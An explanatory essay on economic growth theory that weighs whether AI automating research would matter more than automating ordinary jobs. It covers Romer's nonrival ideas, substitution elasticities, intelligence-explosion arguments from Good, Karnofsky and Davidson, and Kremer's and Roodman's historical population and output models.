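# Why automating research is argued to matter more than matching humans at ordinary jobs

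## Ideas, ordinary work and economic growth

Economic growth is the rise over time in the value of what people produce. Artificial intelligence (AI) could add to it by taking over ordinary paid work, such as driving lorries or keeping accounts, or by taking over research, which produces the designs and methods everyone else relies on. Economists and forecasters disagree about which would change the world more. They mostly argue in the terms of growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why living standards rise.

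### Output, labour, capital and productivity

An economy's output is the total value of the goods and services it produces in a year. Economists call the output of the whole world gross world product. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, also describes it as the number of people multiplied by their average income, since money spent on goods and services becomes, roughly speaking, somebody's income.

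In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky simplifies the standard models of economic growth. Output depends on labour (people doing work), capital (machines, energy sources and nearly everything else that is not labour) and productivity (how much a given amount of labour and capital produces). Economists call this productivity total factor productivity (TFP), write it as A, and treat it as a stand-in for the level of technology.

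Take a village that makes nothing but bread. It has ten bakers and ten ovens, and its output follows a simple rule:

loaves a day = A × √(bakers × ovens)

With A at 100, the village bakes 1,000 loaves a day. The table shows what happens when its inputs or its productivity change.

| Change | Bakers | Ovens | A | Loaves a day | Loaves per baker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
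| Twice the bakers and ovens | 20 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Twice the ovens | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,414 | 141 |
| Four times the ovens | 10 | 40 | 100 | 2,000 | 200 |
| A better recipe | 10 | 10 | 120 | 1,200 | 120 |

A second, identical bakery doubles the amount of bread but doesn't change the output per baker. Extra ovens let each baker make more, but with diminishing returns. The first ten extra ovens add about 41 loaves per oven, and the next twenty add about 29 per oven. Davidson makes the same point with laptops. A billion good new laptops, given to the workers who would gain most from them, would raise world output. After ten billion, another billion would hardly matter, because a laptop needs someone to use it. A better recipe, by contrast, could raise the bakery's output by a fifth with the same people and ovens.

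Real economies have seen a great deal of this last kind of change. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, noted that an hour's work in the United States produced ten times as much value as it had a century before. The raw materials were the same, but people had found better instructions for combining them. For example, iron oxide's only visual use had once been as a pigment, but by 1990 manufacturers were coating plastic tape with it for video recording. Economists in the 1950s attributed nearly all of the rise in output per hour to technology. Later work attributed more of it to labour and capital, though Romer still thought technology was important.

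### Why an idea differs from a good

Romer's paper, which helped him win a Nobel prize in 2018, relies on a distinction between rival and nonrival goods. A good is *rival* if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a loaf, an oven or an hour of a baker's time. A good is *nonrival* if any number of people can use it at once without using it up, as with a recipe, a theorem or a piece of software.

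Romer gives the example of a firm that makes hard disks. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and produces 100,000 drives a year. To double its production, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it does not need to design the drive again. Suppose it had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make. With two factories and 200 workers, it would produce 200,000 of the better drives a year. Doubling every input, including design time, would triple the amount of storage it produces. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it happens because the firm only has to design the drive once, however many factories use the design.

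The economist Charles Jones observes in *Paul Romer* (2019) that one more computer makes one worker more productive, while a new idea, such as the code for the first spreadsheet, can make any number of workers more productive. Adding car workers increases the number of cars made, but not the number made per worker. Adding researchers produces more ideas, and everyone can use all of them, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per head. One of Romer's favourite examples is oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, sugar, salts and minerals in the right proportions that saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Saving one more child takes another packet of ingredients but not another discovery.

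Researchers differ from lorry drivers in the same way. An extra driver moves one more lorry, while an extra researcher may find nothing, or may find a way to pack lorries that lets every haulage firm in the world make a tenth fewer journeys.

Patents, secrecy and copy protection can all keep people from using a nonrival idea, even though they could in principle share it. Romer thought this was partly a good thing, because firms would not pay for research if they could keep none of the gains. An idea also can't make anything by itself. In Jones's example of a new antibiotic, every batch still needs chemists, ingredients and laboratories. Skills are rival, because a person who can add is in one place at a time, and teaching a second person to add takes as much work as teaching the first. Software is a partial exception, since a program that can add costs almost nothing to copy, although every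 running copy needs a chip.

### Idea production, ordinary tasks and automation

*Idea production* is research and development (R&D), the work that produces new designs, methods and knowledge. Universities do some of it, but Romer held that private, profit-seeking firms create the vast majority of designs.

*General task parity* is the point at which AI can do the full range of ordinary paid tasks at least as well and as cheaply as people. Related definitions differ in ways that matter when comparing forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey, uses "high-level machine intelligence" for the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use "artificial general intelligence" for the ability to do all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled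 humans, which leaves out both physical work and price. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, includes both kinds of work, imagining AI for the cognitive tasks and AI with advanced robots for the physical ones. General task parity also requires robots, because ordinary paid work includes physical tasks. The survey's milestone is broader still because it covers every task, including research, so forecasts of it are not about ordinary work alone.

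All of these definitions are about tasks, while people usually talk about jobs. A job is a bundle of tasks, and machines usually take over some of them well before the rest. The same is true of research. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* divides the scientific part of research into reviewing the literature, forming hypotheses, designing a study, collecting data, analysing them and writing up, each of which can be divided further. Machines already do many of these smaller tasks. For example, statistical software has replaced calculation by hand, and search engines have replaced much of the work of searching library shelves.

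Automating a task means switching it from labour to capital. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) state that a firm makes the switch once a machine produces more per pound of running cost than a worker does per pound of wages. Suppose a clerk earns £20 an hour and checks ten invoices an hour, which comes to £2 each. A computer system that costs £6 an hour and checks two invoices an hour costs £3 per invoice, so the clerk keeps the task. If the system improves to four invoices an hour, the cost falls to £1.50 each and the firm switches.

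At the point of switching, when the system manages three invoices an hour, machine and clerk cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in the American industries they studied, the productivity of capital at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. The estimate is rough, because they asked an AI research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

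Being able to automate a task is also different from automating it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call R&D "automatable" once AI, working on its own, can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. They add that firms might still employ people at that point because of regulation or the slow spread of new technology. The survey's respondents were likewise told to consider feasibility, not adoption.

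### How easily one input replaces another

How much an economy gains from cheap machines depends on whether they can replace the inputs that remain scarce. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to another and buyers respond by using 2% more of it relative to the other, σ is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, σ is 0.5.

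*Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), an earlier version of their review, illustrates σ = 0 with left and right shoes, the textbook case of inputs that do not replace each other. Nobody wants more left shoes than right shoes, however cheap left shoes become. Factory-made and handmade goods replace each other much more easily. A factory shirt does most of what a handmade one does, so when factory goods became plentiful after the Industrial Revolution, people bought far more of them and spent a larger share of their incomes on them. Little else can replace food, so its share of spending fell as it became abundant. In general, an input that grows more plentiful earns a larger share of income if σ is above 1 and a smaller share if σ is below 1.

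The bread-making village shows why the number matters so much. Its square-root rule has a σ of exactly 1. The standard formula for other values is

loaves a day = 100 × (½ × bakers^ρ + ½ × ovens^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The next table keeps the number of bakers at ten and adds ovens.

| σ between bakers and ovens | 10 ovens | 40 ovens | 1,000 ovens | Ovens without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
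| 0 (like shoes) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,980 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 30,250 | no ceiling |

If σ is 0.5, even an infinite supply of ovens only doubles the amount of bread, because there are still only ten bakers. If σ is 1 or more, adding ovens can increase the amount of bread without limit, although at 1 each extra oven adds less and less.

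According to Trammell and Korinek's later review, the evidence indicates that σ for labour and capital as a whole is at or below 1 today. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. These figures describe machines that need people to work them, like Davidson's laptops, and may not apply to an AI system that can use the laptop itself. Trammell and Korinek's central question is whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

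The same measure applies between tasks, both inside and outside research. Clancy imagines robots that can analyse data without help but cannot run experiments. If a laboratory can make just as many discoveries with fewer experiments and much more analysis, the effect is the same as if the robots could do everything. Otherwise, discovery can go only as fast as people can run experiments, and experiments become what Jones and Tonetti call a weak link.

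### Exponential and explosive growth

Growth is *exponential* when the economy expands by the same percentage every year, so each doubling takes the same time. The United States has come close to this. By Jones's figures, it has grown roughly 2% a year for 150 years, doubling about every 35 years. Davidson says the world economy has grown about 3% a year since 1900 and doubles every 20 to 30 years. Ten thousand years ago, a doubling took about 3,000 years. The ancient figures are very uncertain, but growth was clearly far slower then.

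Growth is *explosive* when its rate keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Two hypothetical economies both start at size 1 and take 24 years for their first doubling, growing about 3% a year. In the first economy, every later doubling also takes 24 years, while in the second, each takes half as long as the one before.

| Size of the economy | Year reached, exponential | Year reached, explosive |
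|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | 48 | 36 |
| 8 | 72 | 42 |
| 16 | 96 | 45 |
| 32 | 120 | 46.5 |
| 1,024 | 240 | just under 48 |

The two economies look the same for a generation. Then the second grows faster and faster, and because the sum 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 and so on never exceeds 48, it passes every finite size before year 48. Mathematicians call that date a singularity.

Ord (2026) stresses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a rising growth rate does not have to make the economy infinite by a fixed date. Suppose the first doubling took 24 years and later ones took 24/2, 24/3, 24/4 years and so on. The economy would reach 1,024 times its starting size in about 70 years, far sooner than under exponential growth. But the total time needed would keep growing without limit as doublings were added, so the economy would never become infinite. In an earlier review, Trammell and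 Korinek call this slower sort of growth a "Type I growth explosion" and growth that reaches infinity by a fixed date "Type II".

Infinite output is impossible, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it. The usual view is that a model of this kind may describe events well for a while and then fail once some limit starts to slow growth, much as a population levels off when it runs short of room. Exponential growth cannot last forever either. The practical question is how far output would rise before limits slowed it.

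Some authors define "explosive growth" by how fast the economy grows, not by whether its growth accelerates. Davidson means growth of 30% a year, which would double the world economy every two to three years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its previous peak, which excludes mere recovery from a disaster. Steady growth of 30% a year would be explosive by these definitions, even though it is exponential. If the growth rate instead rose from 2% to 3% over a century, the economy would fall far short of both thresholds despite doubling in less and less time.

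## The argument that automating research closes a loop

The idea that machines could speed up their own improvement is almost as old as the computer. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that a machine might help write its own programs. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, turned the idea into an argument.

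### Good's intelligence explosion

Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design a better one. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would make the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

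As Ord observes, the argument relies on repetition. The first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and so on. But a series of ever better machines does not have to explode. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some test of ability and designs one that scores 110. If each later gain is half the one before, the next machines score 115, 117.5 and 118.75, and no machine ever reaches 120.

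Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject Good's "unquestionably". Ideas may become harder to find, or progress may come to depend on something that intelligence can't supply quickly, such as chips or data. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing assumption the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a gain in a machine's intelligence brings an equal gain in the intelligence of the machines it can design.

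*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the threshold with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If the average had been below 1, the reaction would have died away. The speed of growth also depended on the time each step took. A small fraction of the neutrons emerged late, and without that delay the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

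Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. Ord thinks AI might shorten both, but doubts that it could cut the time for a full turn of the loop to nearly zero. If each turn takes at least a month and improves AI by a fixed percentage, progress settles into very fast exponential growth.

Yudkowsky also distinguished Good's thesis from the idea of a general economic speed-up. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled an economy in which computers could run copies of human minds, and found that it would double every few months. This required a great many copies, but none had to be cleverer than a person.

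### Karnofsky's Duplicator

Karnofsky illustrated this second idea in *The Duplicator*, his 2021 essay about a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. A person walks in and two identical people walk out, with the same skills and memories. Each copy costs something to make, but the number of copies is unlimited.

To explain what such a machine would do to growth, Karnofsky begins with two people and two units of food. Each person has one idea, and each idea doubles the amount of food, so output rises from 2 to 4 to 8. Eight units can support eight people, who have eight ideas. Each of these ideas multiplies output by only 1.5, but together they multiply it by almost 26, to 205 units. The last row of the table shows what would have happened if the population had stayed at two.

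| Round | People | New ideas | Each idea multiplies food by | Food afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Second, population grows with food | 8 | 8 | 1.5 | 205 |
| Second, population stays at two | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 18 |

With a fixed population, the two people end up much richer than before, with nine units of food each. But growth has slowed, because they have no more ideas than in the first round and those ideas are weaker.

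Karnofsky thinks roughly this happened to the real economy. For most of history, more food meant more surviving children, and more people meant more ideas, which led to more food. The economist Michael Kremer's population data fit this pattern, although scholars dispute how well it describes the distant past. In the late nineteenth century, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. More output then made people richer instead of increasing their number, and growth stopped accelerating. Money alone couldn't restore the loop, because children take much of their parents' time and energy and need years to grow up. A copied mind would be ready for work at once, so output could again turn into more minds. Karnofsky suggests that the economy might then double every year or even every month.

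The example depends heavily on its numbers. In the second round, the eight ideas each have to add about 19% to match the fourfold growth of the first round. If each added 10%, growth would slow despite the larger population. The eight ideas also have to be different. If eight people had only two distinct ideas among them, output would reach 18, the same as with two people.

A slower example in a footnote begins with 100 people who produce 100 units a year. Making one duplicate takes ten units, and the people's ideas raise productivity by 5%. In the second year, 110 people therefore produce 115.5 units. Growth is slow at first, but eventually output becomes too large for Karnofsky's spreadsheet to display. When he instead made the population grow at a steady exponential rate, the spreadsheet could display about 1,000 years of growth.

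### Why something narrower than general intelligence might suffice

The Duplicator copies people, who can drive lorries and nurse patients as well as invent things. Later in 2021, Karnofsky argued that the loop could start with much less than that, namely AI that can do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology. He named this PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement".

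PASTA could be one system or many. Karnofsky imagined some systems writing papers and others designing manufacturing processes, with "manager" systems to divide up the work and "judge" systems to check whether a paper was original or contained mistakes. None would need to be good at every human job or more intelligent than people. If they were as good as human researchers at finding cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, their numbers could grow and the loop could run. Existing computers helped with research, but Karnofsky thought they had not set off the loop because people still had to do some essential parts of the work, and the number of people was growing slowly.

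In another Cold Takes essay, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky addresses the worry that simulated people would lack physical bodies. They might make poor carers or builders, but he argues that they would only need to increase the supply of computers that can run more of them. That takes raw materials, chip design, manufacturing and energy. They could do the design work entirely on computers, and he expects they could direct robots to do the mining and manufacturing.

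This list is shorter than the list of all human jobs, but it includes many jobs outside the laboratory. For example, if an AI designs a better chip factory, people or machines still have to build it.

### Davidson's economic version

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses growth theory to describe the loop. He calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people can spend part of what they earn on new ones. Labour was accumulable while more food led to more people, which Davidson says stopped being the case in developed countries in about 1880. AI that could replace workers would make labour accumulable again.

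In the bread-making village, suppose robots take over the baking and the village spends a fixed share of its income on more robots and ovens. Doubling the robots and ovens doubles the bread. If the recipe never changes, the village's output grows at a steady, perhaps very fast, rate. If some robots also improve the recipe, each robot brings in more income than those of the last generation, so the village can buy new ones faster and the growth rate rises.

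In this example, growth accelerates because AI does both the baking and the research. Davidson similarly thinks explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks in research, in producing goods and services, and in putting new technology to use. His view therefore doesn't support the claim that automating research would be enough by itself.

In 2021 he put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time for explosive growth this century at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause it at more than one in three. Together these gave a probability of more than 10% that AI would cause explosive growth this century. Without such AI, he thought growth was more likely to slow as the world's population levelled off.

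### The premises and their critics

The versions by Karnofsky and Davidson differ in detail, but the case for research rests on five premises. Each has its own critics.

1. **More minds yield more ideas.** Research takes more than thinking. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI researchers might still depend on human judgement, or on a limited supply of chips for running experiments. If these don't grow along with the number of artificial researchers, each extra researcher adds less.

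2. **Ideas raise output.** Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* objects that formal research accounts for only a small part of economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues raise a different problem. AI might become much better at narrow tasks, such as making the training of AI more efficient, without becoming much better at the broader work that people pay for.

3. **Output can buy more artificial researchers.** In Karnofsky's example, food turns into people by assumption. In reality, money has to turn into chips, power stations and data centres, and a shortage of any of them could hold up the rest. Companies also need a reason to spend the money on research. Epoch AI notes that much of the benefit of a discovery goes to others, so a company might earn more by putting its AI to work on something else.

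4. **The loop outruns the rising difficulty of finding ideas.** Karnofsky accepts that progress speeds up only if the number of minds grows faster than the difficulty. Davidson replies that in the models he studied, with realistic numbers, it does, provided that AI can replace human workers. For AI research specifically, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop was not yet strong enough in 2026 to keep accelerating by itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

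5. **Automating ordinary jobs lacks this effect, or has it more weakly.** Robots that build robots would form a loop of their own. 80,000 Hours cites a model by Erdil and Besiroglu in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each lead to growth of 30% a year, even without any new ideas. Epoch AI goes further and expects broad automation to make growth accelerate, partly because people and firms learn by doing.

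Another objection is that growth may have stopped accelerating in the twentieth century mainly because ideas became harder to find, rather than because families got smaller. If so, copyable minds might not restart the acceleration. Davidson tested this explanation against several growth models. In those models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept rising with output, even with ideas becoming harder to find as quickly as they did. He concluded that smaller families were probably the main cause, but he remained uncertain. His result depends on the models being right, and economists built them partly to explain the same history.

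Some critics reject the conclusion because no large economy has ever grown by 30% a year, though they don't dispute any particular premise. China, for instance, never sustained more than about 10%. Davidson answers that people in the past could have made the same mistake. World growth of about 0.3% a year in 1400 was faster than anything before it, and so was growth of about 3% in the early twentieth century. His reply weakens the objection but gives no reason to expect another jump in growth.

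### What "matters more" could mean

People who say that automating research would matter more than automating ordinary jobs may be making any of three claims.

People who argue that automating research matters more than matching humans at ordinary jobs may mean that research will account for a larger share of AI's total value. Whether it will depends on how much research contributes to the economy compared with everything else people do.

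They may instead mean that automating research has a larger effect per task. Suppose, for illustration, that research makes up 2% of all work and that automating it would add 3 percentage points to annual growth, while automating the other 98% would add 10 points. Automating ordinary work would then add more growth in total, but each hour of research automated would add about fifteen times as much as each hour of ordinary work. Even Epoch AI accepts that a technology used only to automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points to growth.

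Or they may mean that research would be the earlier or more decisive trigger. AI might first take over research, then design the cheap robots that take over ordinary jobs. Most of the economic value would eventually come from the robots, but without automated research they would have arrived much later or not at all.

The loop argument most strongly supports the claim about a trigger, because it concerns how growth speeds up and doesn't address what most AI systems would be doing once growth was fast. Evidence that research is a small part of the economy therefore counts heavily against the claim about total value but much less against the trigger claim.

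### Who holds the view

The heads of the leading AI companies have mostly talked about research as a source of benefits. According to Epoch AI, a critic, Dario Amodei of Anthropic listed five ways AI could help humanity in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and three of them were research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy". Sam Altman of OpenAI has taken a more moderate position, comparing AI to the transistor, which spread throughout the economy, but he still expected AI's effect on science to "surpass everything else".

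These statements come closest to the claim about total value, although a cure for cancer could be AI's greatest benefit without being its largest contribution to output. Epoch AI also emphasizes that Amodei's essay contains no clear argument for growth through broad deployment, but an omission from an essay about benefits is weak evidence of what Amodei thinks about growth.

Others at these companies have focused more on AI's role in building its own successors. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Clark describes a future in which each version of the company's Claude model builds the next without human involvement. OpenAI has set an internal target of an automated AI researcher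 by 2028, according to 80,000 Hours. All three concern AI research in particular, and would matter for the wider economy mainly if that research led to changes elsewhere.

80,000 Hours divides forecasters who expect AI to keep improving into two camps. The "faster" camp, mainly people trained in mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, expects AI to excel at coding and AI research while it still can't do most jobs. In their view, ten million artificial researchers might become 300 million better ones in less than a year, while daily life outside the data centres looks much the same. The "slower" camp, many of them economists, doubts that better software can sustain such a loop. They still expect explosive growth, but over five to twenty years, as income from AI pays for more chips and robots.

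## The historical link between population and technological progress

The main evidence that history ever followed Karnofsky's loop of ideas, food and people comes from Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which compared a simple model with estimates of world population going back to one million BC. Kremer argued that, over a long enough period, the facts supported the idea that more people bring faster progress. Theories of growth already implied this, but economists had usually dismissed it as contrary to the facts.

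### From more people to faster growth

The model begins with invention. Kremer assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, all of them nonrival. If each invention improves technology by some percentage,

growth rate of technology = g × population

where g measures how inventive the average person is.

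Kremer next assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that technology limits the number of people the land can feed. When food is plentiful, the population grows until income per person falls back to the level at which births just replace deaths. Income falls because land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Kremer writes output as A × population^α, where A is technology and α is about two-thirds, so income per person is A divided by the cube root of the population. If A doubles, income returns to its old level only once there are eight times as many people. A 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

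Putting the two assumptions together gives the prediction:

growth rate of population = 3g × population

A population twice as large should therefore have twice the percentage growth rate. By this rule, a population of 10 million that starts out growing at 0.01% a year would take 9,000 years to reach 100 million, another 900 to reach 1 billion and another 90 to reach 10 billion. Ten years after that, it would be infinite. By contrast, animal populations with a limited food supply grow more slowly as they become more crowded.

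The prediction does not require ideas to stay equally easy to find. Kremer also considers a more general rule, proposed by Charles Jones:

growth rate of technology = g × population^λ ÷ A^β

λ is how much progress speeds up when more people work at once, and β is how steeply ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The simple model sets λ to 1 and β to 0. If β is instead 1, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, which is a smaller percentage each time. The population growth rate still rises, in proportion to population^(2/3), because each 1% advance in technology makes ideas 1% harder to find but also brings 3% more people to look for them.

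### A million years of population figures

Kremer tested the prediction using figures mostly from a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. For dates before 10,000 BC he used estimates by the ecologist Edward Deevey, and for recent decades mainly United Nations figures. He then fitted a straight line to population growth in 37 periods. On this line, annual growth rises by about 0.52 percentage points for every additional billion people. The table compares some of his figures with the growth this line implies.

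| Year | People (millions) | Annual growth until the next estimate | Annual growth on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | about 0% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.03% | about 0% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03% | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
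| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Much of this fit comes from the last two centuries, when population and its growth rate both rose enormously. When Kremer gave long periods more weight, the share fell to 62%, though the slope hardly changed. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. The line's largest errors before modern times coincide with disasters, such as the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's people, and the Mongol conquests of China.

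A rising line doesn't prove that people caused the progress, since technology might have sped up its own growth whatever the population. Kremer calculated that for technology alone to explain the population record, each doubling of technology would have to make it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth sped up by nothing like that much. He conceded that this argument doesn't rule out a more complicated rule that changed at some point in the past.

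### Regions separated by rising seas

Kremer also looked for places that had developed separately. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have progressed faster. Kremer compared the regions as they were in about 1500, just after Columbus had restored contact.

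| Region | Land (km²) | People | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 | The most advanced of the five |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | Hunting and gathering, without either |
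| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 | Its people had died out about 4,000 years after the sea rose |

If size were unrelated to technology, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and all five one time in 120. This ordering is better evidence of cause than the population line, because the seas rose for reasons unrelated to inventiveness. But there are only five cases, and a large landmass has other advantages, including more wild plants and animals to domesticate.

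Some of the model's numbers are also wrong. When Kremer adjusted it to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the actual figure. The adjusted model also required people to be roughly six times as inventive as implied by the line he fitted to world population data. He suggested that underestimates of the ancient population might explain part of the gap.

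The longest argument has been about Tasmania, because its people seem to have lost skills they once had. Archaeologists have found bone tools there that later Tasmanians did not make. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Learners try to copy the most skilled person they know, and most end up slightly less skilled. In a large group, someone will usually surpass the original by luck or talent, and the next generation copies that person. This happens less often in a small group, so the hardest skills decay. On this account, the flooding of the land bridge to mainland Australia left a few thousand Tasmanians with too few learners to preserve all their ancestors' skills.

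Dwight Read, another anthropologist, replied in 2006 that Tasmanian tools may simply have suited Tasmanian conditions. In his comparison of hunter-gatherer societies, environment and way of life explained the complexity of their tools better than population did. Krist Vaesen and colleagues went further in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), arguing that neither archaeology nor studies of living peoples supported the link. Henrich and colleagues answered that the relevant number is how many people can learn from each other, including through contact with neighbours, so counting one tribe can give the wrong number.

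Later tests have given the link some support. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies and found that those with larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. In a 2013 experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people design arrowheads and fishing nets on a computer, and the larger groups were better at preserving the more difficult design. Both studies concern how well people maintain and improve skills, which is close to invention but not the same. Neither shows that progress rises in proportion to population.

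Contact between countries also explains why populous countries need not be rich. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but could use inventions from at least as many people. His model therefore applies to all the people who can share ideas, even if those ideas take centuries to spread.

### Roodman's projection

While Kremer studied population, David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for the same pattern in the world's total output. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used estimates that start at $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BC, for 4 million people living on $400 each, and end at $73.6 trillion in 2019. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), gives the full model. In outline,

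growth rate of output = s × output^B + δ + random shocks

The number s sets how strongly output feeds back into growth, and δ allows for steady losses such as tools wearing out. B matters most. Growth is exponential apart from the shocks if B is 0, but if B is above 0, a larger economy tends to grow faster, and without shocks or losses it would reach infinity by a fixed date. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so doubling the economy raises its growth rate by a little under half.

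A plague that delays an invention also delays everything that depends on it, but earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated departures from it as errors. Roodman therefore borrowed mathematics that economists had developed for pricing financial options, in which each shock changes the starting point for what follows. He used it to simulate thousands of alternative histories. In one, the economy exploded before 3000 BC, and in others it still had not exploded by AD 5000. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

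When Roodman ran the model forward from 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Including estimates back to one million BC changed the date to 2041, and also using annual figures after 1950 changed it to 2060. A version based on population alone gave 2175, presumably because it reflected falling birth rates.

Roodman did not expect infinite output in 2047 or at any other time. His equations treat innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread around the world instantly, while real inventions take time to adopt. The equations also leave out energy and natural resources. When he added resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. The model also assumes that people invest a fixed share of their income, although they would surely change their behaviour as the world changed.

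He concluded from the projection that an economy whose growth rises with its size is unstable and might either surge or crash. He thought AI would be the most plausible cause of another surge. The projection assumes only that whatever made growth accelerate in the past will continue to do so, and it contains no information about AI.

### One long acceleration or a few jumps

Kremer and Roodman relied on the same atlas for much of their early population data. The atlas is frank about its methods: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" (quoted by Roodman). It often infers a population's size from judgments about its economy, which is a problem for anyone using the figures to study how the two are related.

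The researcher Ben Garfinkel concluded in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC ultimately came from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Whether growth sped up after AD 1 also depends on the population estimate for that year. With Kremer's figure of 170 million people, population grew by about 0.037% a year over the previous 10,000 years and 0.061% a year over the next 1,500. If there were really 255 million people, 50% more, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slowed down. An error of that size is quite possible, since one widely used database, which Roodman drew on to weight his data, puts the uncertainty for AD 1 at 75% in either direction.

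Kremer had a partial answer to this. If an estimate is too low, growth in the following period looks too high, so random errors make small populations appear to grow faster, which works against his result. McEvedy and Jones, who compiled the atlas, also believed that population had risen in bursts after great inventions, which should have biased their guesses away from a smooth acceleration. Roodman checked his own result by scaling the oldest figures up or down by a factor of almost three, and later ones by less. The projected date moved only to 2043 or 2050. But he moved all the figures in the same direction, which does not test for a large error in one of them.

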